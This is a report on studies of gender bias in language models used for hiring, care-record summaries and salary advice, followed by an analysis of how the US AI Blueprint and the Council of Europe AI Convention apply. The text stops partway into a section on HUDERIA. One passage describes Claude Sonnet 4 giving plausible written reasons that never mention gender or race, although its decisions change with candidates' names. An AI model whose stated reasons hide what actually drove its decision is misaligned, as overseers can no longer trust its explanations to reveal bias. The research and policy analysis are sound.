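Most of these gaps are small. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the older models, favoured women by 5.80 points, which means that for every 1,000 matched pairs, 58 more women than men got an interview. No other model favoured women by more than 2.12 points. A small gap can still affect many people if thousands of employers use the same model, and each man who loses an interview this way loses it because of his sex.

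The test was simpler than real recruitment. The models saw the employer, job title and location but not the full job description, and they had to answer in one word. The evidence on older models is also limited, because GPT-3.5 was the only model tested from before 2024.

Other studies found the same preference for women. Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions and found it in nearly all of them, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found a slight preference for women in *Auditing large language models*. But in *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found that most of the models they tested tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. They used 332,044 real job adverts and asked several mid-sized open models (which anyone can download and run) whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview.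 Women did worse in occupations that men dominate and better in those associated with women, so an average over all jobs would hide part of the pattern.

Simple tests may also understate the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs of IT workers and told them not to discriminate. With little other information, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompt also included details a real employer might give, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

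Karvonen and Marks also had some models write out their reasons before answering. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 selected Black and female candidates for interview at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than others, and its decision on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's name and pronouns. Its written reasons never mentioned race or gender. In one example, it described government experience as transferable when the name on the CV was Tamika Williams, but counted the same experience against the candidate when the name was Todd Baker. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would have found it sensible, so reading a model's reasons is a poor way to check it for bias.

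### Unequal descriptions of people in records

Some local authorities and health services use language models to shorten long case notes. Rickman tested four models on his 617 pairs of care records: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and two models from 2019 for comparison. Each model summarised both versions of every record at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference in the topics or words it used for women and men, but Gemma did. The original notes were identical apart from gender, yet Gemma's summaries of the male versions contained about 5 per cent more words and phrases about physical health (15,065 against 14,391) and about 8 per cent more about mental health (3,623 against 3,351) than its summaries of the female versions.

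The wording differed more than the totals. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's described a hospital admission after a fall and treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Another summary described a man with a complex medical history and no care package, while the summary for a woman with the same notes described her as independent "despite" her limitations.

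The gap arose mainly because Gemma left out women's conditions, not because it added illnesses to the men's summaries. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original notes and found only 18 cases, 11 of them in summaries about women.

A social worker who read only the summaries might conclude that the man needed help sooner. The study did not test this, since nobody used the summaries to allocate care, and a visit to the person's home might correct a false impression. The notes came from one borough and were at most 500 words long, much shorter than a full care record. Both Gemma and Llama 3 have newer versions, so the results are more useful as evidence that models can differ greatly on this task than for choosing a model today.

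### Unequal answers to users

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, the largest of these studies of advice, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent language models 86,000 requests for help with job negotiations. The main experiment used 80,000 of these requests, which described candidates with identical qualifications and indicated gender only through first names and pronouns. The four models were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

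All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. The average gap was $5,820, but Born and colleagues put little weight on it because the models differed so much. In a separate experiment with 6,000 open-ended requests in which the user stated their gender, recommendations for men were $2,408 higher on average.

Each model also ranked 25 things that a candidate might negotiate. Remote work, parental leave and flexible hours ranked higher for women, while company shares, relocation assistance and severance pay ranked higher for men. In the open-ended experiment, 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, though there was nothing about children or family in any of the requests.

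To check whether this pattern matched traditional roles, the researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more strongly people associated an item with caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women. The correlation was strong (0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

A possible defence of the models is that women may, on average, care more about flexible work, so the advice would suit more of them. Born and colleagues reply that the users had said nothing about their preferences, and that applying a group's average to an individual is a form of discrimination even when the average is accurate. Their reply is strongest for pay, because a woman may want flexible hours, but it is hard to see why she would want a lower opening figure for the same job. The defence is stronger for parental leave, although a chatbot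 could ask users what matters to them.

The study measured advice, not what people did with it. A user might ignore the suggested figure, and an employer might refuse it. The study covered American jobs and requests in English, and the names were all typical of White Americans.

Bias in answers to users can also disadvantage men. Chinese researchers gave ten models 1,298 descriptions of personal conflicts, matched so that only gender-related details changed. The models blamed men more harshly than women for the same conduct and showed them less empathy, according to *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026). Smaller differences appear in everyday questions. In an example from *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), a man and a woman ask xAI's Grok-4 how to talk about splitting the bill on a second date. Neither states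 a preference, but two of the three answers to the man assume that he would rather pay, and the answers to the woman use phrases such as "makes me feel valued".

### Why the findings point in different directions

Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement, because the same model can favour women in one task and men in another. Four of the studies included Gemini 2.5 Flash:

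| Task | Result for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Interview decision, few details | No significant gap | Gao and colleagues |
| Interview decision, with company details | Favoured women | Karvonen and Marks |
| Salary advice | Higher targets for men | Born and colleagues |
| Animal stories | 62.7% male characters, 1.7% female | Finkley and colleagues |

Similarly, Llama 3.3 70B favoured women in Gao and colleagues' hiring test but recommended higher salaries for men in Born and colleagues' study.

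Safety training, the further training that teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, is a plausible cause. Discrimination in hiring is an obvious target for such training. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that it produced the preference for women in their hiring test, and Gao and colleagues think the same about the change after GPT-3.5. Salary advice and animal stories look less like discrimination, so developers may have done less about them and left more of the stereotypes from the original training text in place. This would fit the results in the table, but nobody has shown it directly, which would require testing the same model before and after its safety training. Born and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the effect of safety training from the effects of the original training text or the developer's standing instructions.

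The careers page Karvonen and Marks used for Meta included statements about diversity, which might have pushed the models towards women and Black candidates. When they deleted those statements, the bias stayed about the same size, so the statements don't explain it.

The wording of a task also affects results. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Sivakaminathan and Musi found that adverts in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT repeated this pattern when it assessed candidates. This may be one reason why Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, who used the text of real adverts, found a preference for men in some occupations. Design choices can also change the result for a single model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two research teams that tested the same version of GPT-3.5 on CVs. The first found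 extensive gender bias and the second found none. The second team did find discrimination based on pregnancy, which swapping names alone would not have revealed.

Instructions to the model can have a larger effect than any of this. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote essays recommending careers for women and men. Its recommendations matched the stereotype for the person's gender 35 per cent of the time under neutral instructions and 74 per cent of the time under deliberately biased ones. The neutral result looks better than it is, because the model recommended stereotypically male jobs to 67.5 per cent of both women and men, and hardly ever recommended a stereotypically female job to anyone. A name-swap test would find no gap here because, as with the animals, the model treated both genders equally by making male the default.

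Finally, studies report the size of a bias in different ways, so similar results can look very different. Many use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. Suppose a model gives every woman 80 or 81 points out of 100 and every man 82 or 83. The gap is only two points, but the spread is half a point, so *d* is 4, which would be enormous in most research on people. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found values above 2 in CV scoring and attributes the highest partly to narrow spreads like this one. Born and colleagues' salary gaps had values of only 0.14 to 0.56, although a gap of $15,915 is large in practice. A buyer comparing models therefore also needs to know the gap in points, interviews or dollars.

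### Laboratory results and deployed systems

All of these results come from laboratory tests, not from products in use. The researchers ran the models themselves or sent requests to them, and no real applicant, patient or employee received a decision as a result. Some of the materials made the tests more realistic. Gao and colleagues used real job adverts, Rickman used real care records, and Born and colleagues modelled their open-ended requests on those of professionals who had used an AI negotiation coach.

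A deployed system may behave differently from the model inside it. The company that sells it adds its own instructions, and may add filters or information about the user from earlier conversations. A recruiter may overrule the system's ranking of candidates or follow it without checking it. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a few paragraphs about the employer brought back a bias that had seemed to be gone, so a test that finds no bias in a model alone is weak evidence that a recruitment tool built on it is unbiased.

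Outsiders can seldom compare how a system treats women and men. An employer usually has the data to compare the offers it made to each, but a woman who asks a chatbot for advice cannot see what it would have told a man in her position. Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, faces a US lawsuit over alleged discrimination. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the company must face claims that the software discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the software was biased.

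### What reduces the bias

The simplest way to reduce gender bias is to test several models on the intended task and choose the one with the smallest gender gap. A council that chose Llama 3 over Gemma would have avoided the differences Rickman found, without any technical work. The choice has to fit the task, because a model can show little bias on one task and more on another. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gender gap in Gao and colleagues' hiring test but still suggested higher salaries for men.

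Many companies rely on instructions such as "do not discriminate". Karvonen and Marks tried four versions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fair hiring principles. In the simple setting, all kinds of bias stayed close to zero, but the same instructions failed when the researchers added company details. The racial gap in Mistral Small, a French open model, rose from 2 points to 11, and the gender gaps followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Having the model explain its reasons first removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the researchers told the model to be highly selective.

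Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal processing. As a model reads a CV, it turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, which can carry information about the candidate's gender. The researchers averaged these numbers over texts about men and over texts about women. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, which works as a scale from "male" to "female". For each new CV, they shifted the model's numbers to the midpoint of that scale.

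As a simplified example, suppose texts about men average 4 on the scale and texts about women average −2, so the midpoint is 1. CVs at 3.5 and −1.5 both move to 1, and the model can no longer use this scale to tell them apart. If **v** is the list of numbers, **u** the direction and *b* the midpoint, the new list is **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**, where **v**·**u** is the CV's original position on the scale. Only that position changes. The researchers did this for gender and race together, at every stage of the model's processing.

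The method cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test on the four edited open models, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked when a CV hinted at race only through a college affiliation, a clue that would remain if the name were deleted. The study did not include the same check for gender, which a CV might hint at through membership of a women's chess club.

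The loss of general ability varied between models. On a standard test of knowledge, Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 points and that of Gemma-3 12B, a smaller Google model, by 3.7. In the realistic setting, the change also raised the share of candidates Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5 to 67 per cent, which would give an employer a quarter more people to interview. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the removal of bias, but an employer would still need to check whether the model was choosing suitable candidates.

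The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers. A company has that access if it runs an open model on its own computers, but generally not if it sends CVs to a commercial model over the internet. In that case, it would have to ask the developer to make the change or choose a different model.

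## Which systems and which organisations are covered

Gender bias in a hiring tool can start with the company that trained the language model, the company that built the tool on it, or the employer that uses it. The Blueprint's recommendations apply to all three, in the public and private sectors. The Convention applies in full to public bodies and to companies acting for them, but each government chooses how to deal with other private companies.

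### The Blueprint's two-part test

The Blueprint applies to automated systems that could meaningfully affect the American public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy did not limit it to AI, because definitions of AI change quickly and simpler tools can do the same harm.

The first part of the test, whether something is an automated system, excludes very little. The term covers any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform policy, collect data or "otherwise interact with individuals and/or communities". A spreadsheet that ranks applicants by exam results qualifies, as does every chatbot, because it interacts with people. The only exception is "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, which has no influence on decisions.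 A company that only rents out storage for a hiring firm's files would fall outside the Blueprint.

The second part narrows the scope more. The office listed three kinds of interest that a system might affect:

- civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, including protection from discrimination
- equal opportunities, including access to education, housing, credit and employment
- access to critical resources or services, such as healthcare, social services, government benefits and non-deceptive information about goods and services.

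A system needs only the potential to affect one of these, so nobody has to show that it has already caused harm. The Blueprint does not define "meaningfully", but an appendix gives examples of systems that may qualify, including hiring algorithms, tools that support clinical decisions, and software that collates information for officials who decide on benefits. The appendix also lists "any system that has the meaningful potential to lead to algorithmic discrimination". An organisation therefore can't conclude that its system falls outside the Blueprint without first asking whether the system might discriminate.

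### A hiring product, casual chat and a general-purpose model

A program that uses a language model to rank CVs passes both parts of the test, because it aids decisions and those decisions affect employment. It stays in scope even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

Casual chat usually meets only the first part of the test. A chatbot that tells a joke or suggests a recipe is interacting with someone, but its answer has no meaningful effect on that person's rights or opportunities. But a woman who asks about salary and follows biased advice of the kind Born and colleagues found could end up with lower pay.

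A general-purpose model is harder to classify because the same model can tell jokes, give salary advice and rank applicants. One could argue that it is outside the Blueprint until someone builds a hiring product on it. Nearly all the examples in the Blueprint's appendix are systems with a particular purpose, such as tenant screening, and the science office wrote the document before ChatGPT existed.

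But the test depends on what a system has the potential to do, and the appendix allows for systems "that may not yet exist". Under the Blueprint's principle on safe systems, designers should also protect people from harm caused by unintended but foreseeable uses. A developer could hardly argue that it did not foresee recruiters using its model. The Blueprint is therefore better read as covering most general-purpose models. Following it need not be a heavy burden, because the office wanted protective measures to be proportionate to the risk. A developer could test the model thoroughly on hiring and salary advice, and only lightly on jokes.

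The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights offers advice to designers, developers and deployers, from governments at all levels to "companies of all sizes". It makes allowances for law enforcement and national security, but not for small firms or unreleased systems. A five-person start-up should therefore look for gender bias while designing its product.

### What the Convention counts as an AI system

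Article 2 of the Council of Europe treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. A language model fits this definition because it infers from a prompt which words to produce. Because outputs include content, the definition covers a model that writes stories or summarises care notes as well as one that scores applicants.

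The drafters took the Convention's definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had revised it in November 2023. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says they wanted to separate AI from simpler software that only follows rules written by people. In this respect the Convention is narrower than the Blueprint. If an employer programs an online form to reject anyone with a career break of more than a year, the Blueprint covers the form but the Convention probably doesn't, even though the form may exclude as many women as a model that has learned the same rule from data.

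An AI system must also have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, a condition much like the second part of the Blueprint's test. A CV-ranking program meets this condition because a biased ranking could violate the ban on discrimination, while a chatbot that can only suggest recipes probably does not.

The Convention applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of such systems. The drafters gave eight examples of these activities:

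1. planning and design
2. data collection and processing
3. development, including fine-tuning an existing model for a specific task
4. testing
5. supply
6. deployment
7. operation and monitoring
8. retirement.

The activities can overlap or start again when a system changes substantially, and gender bias can enter during several of them. A developer might train a model on text that describes men's illnesses in more detail than women's. A software firm might then fine-tune it on a council's old case notes, which have their own biases, and the council might let social workers read only the summaries. All of these are lifecycle activities, whichever organisation carries them out.

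### Public bodies and companies acting for them

Article 3(1)(a) requires each Party to apply the Convention to the activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf". The drafters understood "public authority" to mean any public-law body, from a town council to a supranational institution, and any private person who exercises official powers. A company can act on an authority's behalf by working under a contract with it or by providing a public service.

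In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, writes that this follows a general rule of international law. When a state delegates public powers to a private body, or directs what it does, the body's conduct counts as the state's own. Stoyanova notes that people may disagree about what "acting on behalf" of an authority means.

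Suppose a council pays a company to assess older people's needs, and the company uses a language model to summarise their records. The company is acting for the council, so the Convention applies in full. The developer that trained the model probably isn't acting for the council if it sells the same model to thousands of other customers. But the drafters also mentioned public procurement, so the Convention covers the council's decision to buy the model or hire a company that uses it. That decision can matter a great deal, given the differences Rickman found between models.

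### National security and defence

Article 3(2) allows a Party not to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. The exclusion depends on the activity's purpose, not the technology, so if an intelligence agency and a hospital use the same language model, the hospital's use is still covered. Ordinary police work is also covered, as long as national security is not at stake. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether, in wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute.

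Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, object to such blanket exemptions. Writing from the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, they point out that the European Court of Human Rights usually asks whether a particular security measure is necessary and proportionate. The drafters answer that other human rights law, including those requirements where they apply, still binds states in these fields. A woman rejected by an army's screening model might therefore have a discrimination claim under other law, even if the Convention did not apply.

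### Bias from training and the research exclusion

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". Language models pick up many gendered associations in training, so the exclusion could seem to put a major source of gender bias outside the treaty's scope.

Paragraph 33 of the Explanatory Report limits the Convention's exclusion for research and development to systems that are not yet available for use and whose testing poses no potential threat to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under paragraph 34, systems that become available should "in principle" comply with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development".

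Suppose a company trains a model in 2027 on job adverts written mainly for men, and releases it in 2028. The Convention does not apply to the training before the release. Afterwards, it covers how the company designed the model, including its choice of adverts. A government that applies the Convention to private developers could not ignore the resulting bias just because it arose during research.

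Some testing is covered even before a system is released, because it can affect people's rights. A researcher who runs invented CVs through an unreleased model does not affect anyone's rights. But when an employer uses the same model to decide which real applicants to interview, a woman can lose her chance of the job, even if the employer calls it a trial.

Earlier drafts of the treaty expressly covered design and development. Babická and Giacomin criticise the exclusion because it prevents an early check on whether a technology respects human rights. By the time a model is released, its developer has paid for the training and may be reluctant to repeat it. Article 16 partly meets this objection because governments must require testing before first use where appropriate. But the rule that compliance extends back to design appears only in the Explanatory Report, which is not authoritative.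 The treaty also does not define "available for use", so it is unclear whether a model that only the developer's staff can use would count.

### The choice about private companies

The first published drafts of the convention, from June 2022 and early 2023, covered both public and private actors. Stoyanova shows that they referred to "AI providers" and "AI users" and gave the people affected specific rights, such as a right to human review. The July 2023 draft removed these terms and the direct regulation of private companies.

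The dispute continued until the last months of the negotiations. According to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a report by the law firm Akin Gump, the negotiators reached a stalemate in January 2024. The United States and several allies threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. They wanted each state to have the choice of opting in to covering companies, while the EU wanted companies covered by default, with a right to opt out.

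The final text does not let any Party ignore private companies. Under Article 3(1)(b), each Party must "address risks and impacts" arising from their AI activities. It must also declare, when it signs or ratifies, which of two methods it will use:

- It can apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention to private companies. These include the article on equality, the rules on remedies and the duty to assess risks.
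- It can take "other appropriate measures".

A Party can change its declaration at any time. The Treaty Database entry on the Council of Europe treaty records such declarations from only three of the 21 signatories: Norway, the EU and Ukraine. The others, including the United States and the United Kingdom, can wait until they ratify to make one.

### Norway, the EU and Ukraine

Suppose a company trains a chatbot that tells women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men, and sells subscriptions to it in Norway, the EU and Ukraine. None of the three declarations binds the company directly, and none has taken effect because the Convention is not yet in force.

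Norway declared in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Its government would therefore need measures on equality, remedies and risk assessment that cover private companies, though existing Norwegian law might be enough. The government could not answer a complaint about a company's chatbot by arguing that Article 10 concerns only public bodies.

When the EU ratified in May 2026, it declared that it will apply the same chapters to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, "through the implementation of" the AI Act. This includes a California company that sells its chatbot in Germany. The company would look for its duties in the AI Act, which has stricter rules for riskier systems and separate rules for general-purpose models. If the Act required nothing about biased salary advice, the declaration would not by itself add that requirement.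 The EU added that its other laws may also apply, and these could include the equality directives.

Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025 but did not name any. It could pass a law, issue guidance or agree a voluntary code with the industry, since the drafters accepted that voluntary measures can count. The company could not tell from the declaration what, if anything, it would have to do about the chatbot.

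Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two options. Even a government that chooses the first has much freedom in how it carries out the Convention, so a developer might face similar rules in Norway and Ukraine. The main difference is what each government is accountable for. Norway would have to implement every article in the five chapters, while Ukraine would have to show only that it had addressed the risks in keeping with the treaty's purpose.

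### Did the Convention let private companies off?

Many critics objected to the draft treaty's separate treatment of the private sector. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the draft but unanimously approved an opinion that called this treatment "a significant loophole". The Assembly noted that private companies develop and use many AI systems, and urged member states to apply the Convention to them in full. Civil society groups had made a similar demand in ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024). Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated systems, warned that rules that did not reliably cover private companies would be "a blank check for Big Tech".

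Babická and Giacomin objected more specifically that neither the treaty nor the Explanatory Report explains what "other appropriate measures" are. A company therefore cannot predict what a government will require, and it is hard to tell when a government has done too little.

Paragraphs 29 and 30 of the Explanatory Report state that every Party must address risks from the private sector. Governments must take measures, which need not be laws, rather than merely acknowledge the risks. They may not use their choice of measures to cut back their existing human rights obligations. Governments that do not apply the Convention's principles to private companies are also expected to develop their approaches over time.

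This answers the charge that the treaty exempts private companies, but Babická and Giacomin's criticism still applies, because a government could cite a voluntary code that few developers follow and argue that it had done enough. The drafters set no deadline for the progress they expected.

This matters more for companies that develop models than for companies that use them. Equinet (2024), the European network of equality bodies, complained that the treaty was out of line with national and EU law, which already forbids private companies to discriminate. Those laws continue to apply whatever a government declares, so an employer in the EU that rejects women because of a biased model can still face a claim under them. The model's developer, however, did not reject anyone and may have no legal relationship with the applicants.

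The Council of Europe's later *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) treats public and private organisations more evenly. It calls on member states to ensure that both comply with their equality obligations throughout the lifecycle of AI systems. It refers to deployers and to providers, who include developers. But this non-binding text is addressed only to member states, so it does not cover the United States, where many of the largest developers are based.

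### Coverage by type of organisation

The table assumes that the system could affect people's rights or opportunities and that the Convention is in force for the country concerned.

| Organisation | Blueprint | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as a company that trains a language model | Recommendations apply from the design stage | Depends on the Party's declaration, unless the developer acts for a public authority; training comes into scope once the model is available for use |
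| Private deployer, such as an employer that screens CVs | Recommendations apply | Depends on the Party's declaration, unless the deployer acts for a public authority |
| Public deployer, such as a council that summarises care records | Recommendations apply, with allowances for law enforcement and national security | Applies in full, except for national security and defence |

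## What each document asks for: testing, reducing bias and redress

The Blueprint gives organisations detailed advice on finding and reducing bias. Most of it works for a language model if organisations test what the model produces instead of trying to clean all its training text. The Convention leaves the methods to governments. Under either document, a woman who suspects discrimination can see her own result but not what a man would have received.

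### Assessing equity and choosing data

The Blueprint's technical companion lists its steps against discrimination roughly in the order an organisation would take them. Many suit a program that reads a table with a column for each fact about a person. A language model's training text has no such columns and no labels marking passages as male or female.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy put an equity assessment first. The people who develop, use or oversee a system should examine its data, the history behind the data and the system's goals, and work out which groups the system might harm. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this for every use, because it does not know them all, but the companion also allows an organisation to make the assessment when it acquires a system. The developer can therefore assess the uses it foresees, such as ranking CVs, and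 each customer can assess its own. A council that wants to use a model to summarise care notes could ask social workers and older people which omissions would do the most harm. If they name falls and delirium, the council can test whether the summaries leave these out.

The next step is to choose data that represents the communities where the organisation plans to use the system, and to review that data for historical bias. A developer cannot fully do either for a language model's training text, because the text comes from whoever happened to publish, the model may serve users anywhere, and the developer seldom knows whether a woman wrote a particular passage.

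The developer can check even a very large text by taking a random sample. If "she" rather than "he" appears in 80 per cent of 10,000 randomly chosen passages about nurses, the share among all such passages is very probably between 79 and 81 per cent, however large the text is. Representative text can still teach the model a stereotype, which is a harder problem.

A workable version of the Blueprint's standard would have the developer sample the training text to decide which stereotypes to test for. The developer could apply the standard in full to smaller datasets, such as the human judgements it uses in further training. The standard also covers test data. A council could test a summariser on its own past notes, including the kinds of record Rickman had to leave out of his name-swap test. A person would have to check the summaries of those records against the originals.

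### Looking for proxies

The science office recommended removing any proxies that testing reveals. If the data is in a table, an analyst can calculate how closely each column correlates with sex and delete a column that acts as a proxy, such as one for career breaks. A CV isn't divided into columns, and deleting the name still leaves other clues to sex, such as attendance at a women's college or the style of writing.

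An employer can measure how much information about sex remains in CVs without names by training a simple program to guess applicants' sex from them. With equal numbers of women and men, random guessing would be right about half the time, so a program that is right 85 per cent of the time shows that a lot of information remains. This doesn't show whether the language model uses that information. To find out, the employer can change one suspected proxy at a time, for instance by submitting the same CV with and without a 14-month career break. These tests need no labels in the training text, but they find only the proxies that somebody thought of.

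Under the companion, an organisation that can't remove a proxy should at least make sure that the proxy doesn't carry undue weight and monitor the results closely. Elsewhere, the companion says that a feature's "historical connection to the outcome" is not enough to make it relevant. Suppose an employer shows a model the CVs of its best past recruits, most of them men, and the model starts to favour applicants who played rugby. The employer would need a better reason to count rugby than the fact that past recruits played it.

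The companion also calls for a written justification of each feature in the data. Where a system derives a very large number of features, an overall description of how it derives them is enough. No language model could meet this standard without that exception, because it has far too many internal features to justify one by one, and most of them have no names.

### Measuring disparities and reducing them

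The companion recommends several kinds of disparity test, both before deployment and in use:

- **Performance by group:** how often the system makes mistakes about women and about men, such as rejecting a qualified applicant.
- **Parity:** whether women and men receive the favourable result at the same rate.
- **Calibration:** whether a score means the same for both. If 60 per cent of the men who score 70 do well in the job, about 60 per cent of the women who score 70 should too.

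These measures can conflict. If female and male applicants would succeed in the job at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot be calibrated for both groups and also give both the same rates of wrong rejection and wrong acceptance. The companion doesn't rank the measures, so an organisation has to defend the choice it makes.

Disparity testing suits language models better than any of the Blueprint's other steps. The training text needs no gender labels, because the tester can swap names to change the gender or use the recorded sex of real applicants. The measures fit a model that answers yes or no or gives a score. But a summary or advice has no single right answer, so the tester must first decide what to count, such as diagnoses left out or dollars suggested.

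A chatbot company usually doesn't know its users' gender, and asking all of them would mean collecting more personal data. The companion allows for this by accepting tests on a sample and asking organisations to keep demographic data separate from the data the system uses. The company could ask volunteers to state their gender, then compare the chatbot's answers across genders.

The companion asks for every disparity to be documented and justified, but nobody could do that for a chatbot that answers questions on every subject. In a workable version, the developer would name the tasks with serious consequences and decide before testing how large a gap calls for action. If it tests 200 tasks at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about ten will show a gender gap by chance even if the model has none, so it should repeat those tests with new inputs before changing anything.

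An employer can try to reduce a disparity by comparing models or changing the input data, as the companion suggests. Neither requires seeing the training text. The employer could also give the model a narrower task, such as listing each applicant's qualifications, and leave the ranking to a recruiter. It should test again after each change, because experiments show that instructions not to discriminate can fail in realistic settings. If nothing reduces the disparity enough, the companion advises reconsidering whether to use the system at all.

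Sometimes a system is biased because of what it is designed to predict. The science office described a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients generally had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. Researchers reduced the bias by having it predict something closer to illness, such as active chronic conditions. An employer who uses a language model to find people who will "fit in" risks a similar mistake, since the model may measure fit by resemblance to the current staff.

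### Monitoring, outside evaluation and publication

The Blueprint makes the organisation that uses a system responsible for monitoring it, and calls for more frequent monitoring when the risks are higher. Monitoring matters more for language models than for most software because a developer may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so an employer's results can shift even if the employer has changed nothing. One remedy is to run a fixed set of a few thousand paired CVs whenever the model or its instructions change. The employer should keep the set private so that no developer trains a model on it, and should also compare the results of real applicants at regular intervals. If the employer finds a disparity that it cannot fix, the companion recommends returning to the earlier procedure if that was fairer.

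The companion also treats the performance of the existing procedure, whether human or automated, as the minimum for a new system. An employer could therefore test its recruiters on the paired CVs too. If the recruiters favoured men by six percentage points and the model by two, the model would be an improvement, but the employer would still have a disparity to document.

The science office wanted researchers, journalists and auditors to have unfiltered access to the deployment-ready version of a system so that they could evaluate it independently. An organisation should not be able to withdraw that access without a reasonable and verified justification. Outsiders can already pay to query many commercial models. Testing a hiring product is harder, because a researcher cannot send 5,000 invented applicants to an employer's live system without permission. The seller could provide a test account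 that works exactly like the live product, including the employer's own instructions.

The last step is an algorithmic impact assessment, a report on the consultation, the equity assessment, the disparity tests, any remaining disparities and the attempts to reduce them. It should identify who carried out the assessment and who evaluated the system, and the organisation should publish it whenever possible. Developers of large language models already publish test results in documents often called system cards. But a model's general bias score is of little use for judging a particular hiring tool, so the deployer needs its own report. To be useful, that report should include the exact version of the model and the gender gap measured in interviews or dollars.

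### Article 16, item by item

Article 16 of the Council of Europe treaty requires each Party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of the principles in Chapter III, which include gender equality under Article 10. As under Article 10, existing measures can be enough. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, these can include administrative guidance and court decisions. The report also lists recruitment and the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses whose effects could violate human rights.

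Article 16(2) lists seven features the measures must have. The table applies them to a council that summarises care notes, because the Convention covers public bodies in full.

| Article 16(2) | What the measures must do | A possible version for the council |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Take account of context and intended use | Assess the summaries as a basis for decisions about care, not the model in general |
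| (b) | Take account of how severe and how probable the effects are | Treat a missing hospital admission as more serious than a change in tone, and estimate how often each occurs |
| (c) | Consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake | Consult older people and their carers |
| (d) | Apply repeatedly throughout the lifecycle | Assess the system before purchase, before launch and in use |
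| (e) | Include monitoring | Check a sample of summaries of women's and men's records against the full notes each month |
| (f) | Include documentation of risks, effects and the approach to managing them | Record the test results and the reasons for each decision |
| (g) | Require testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes | Run a name-swap test before launch, and again when the supplier changes the model |

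Article 16(3) also requires each Party to have measures that seek to ensure that harmful effects are "adequately addressed". Organisations should use what they learn from dealing with these effects in later risk management. Under Article 16(4), each Party must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, though it doesn't have to ban any of them.

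Article 16 is much less specific than the Blueprint. It names no statistical measure and does not require an outside evaluator or published results. A government can decide that testing is not "appropriate" for a certain kind of system. It is also unclear when a language model has been "significantly modified". A new version of the model should usually count. Governments would do well to count new instructions to the same model too, because Karvonen and Marks found that a few paragraphs about the employer were enough to bring back a bias.

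### HUDERIA

The committee that negotiated the Convention adopted a method for such assessments in November 2024. Its name, HUDERIA, refers to the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method is not binding, and a government can fulfil Article 16 in other ways. It has four parts, which a company planning to rank job applicants with a language model might use as follows:

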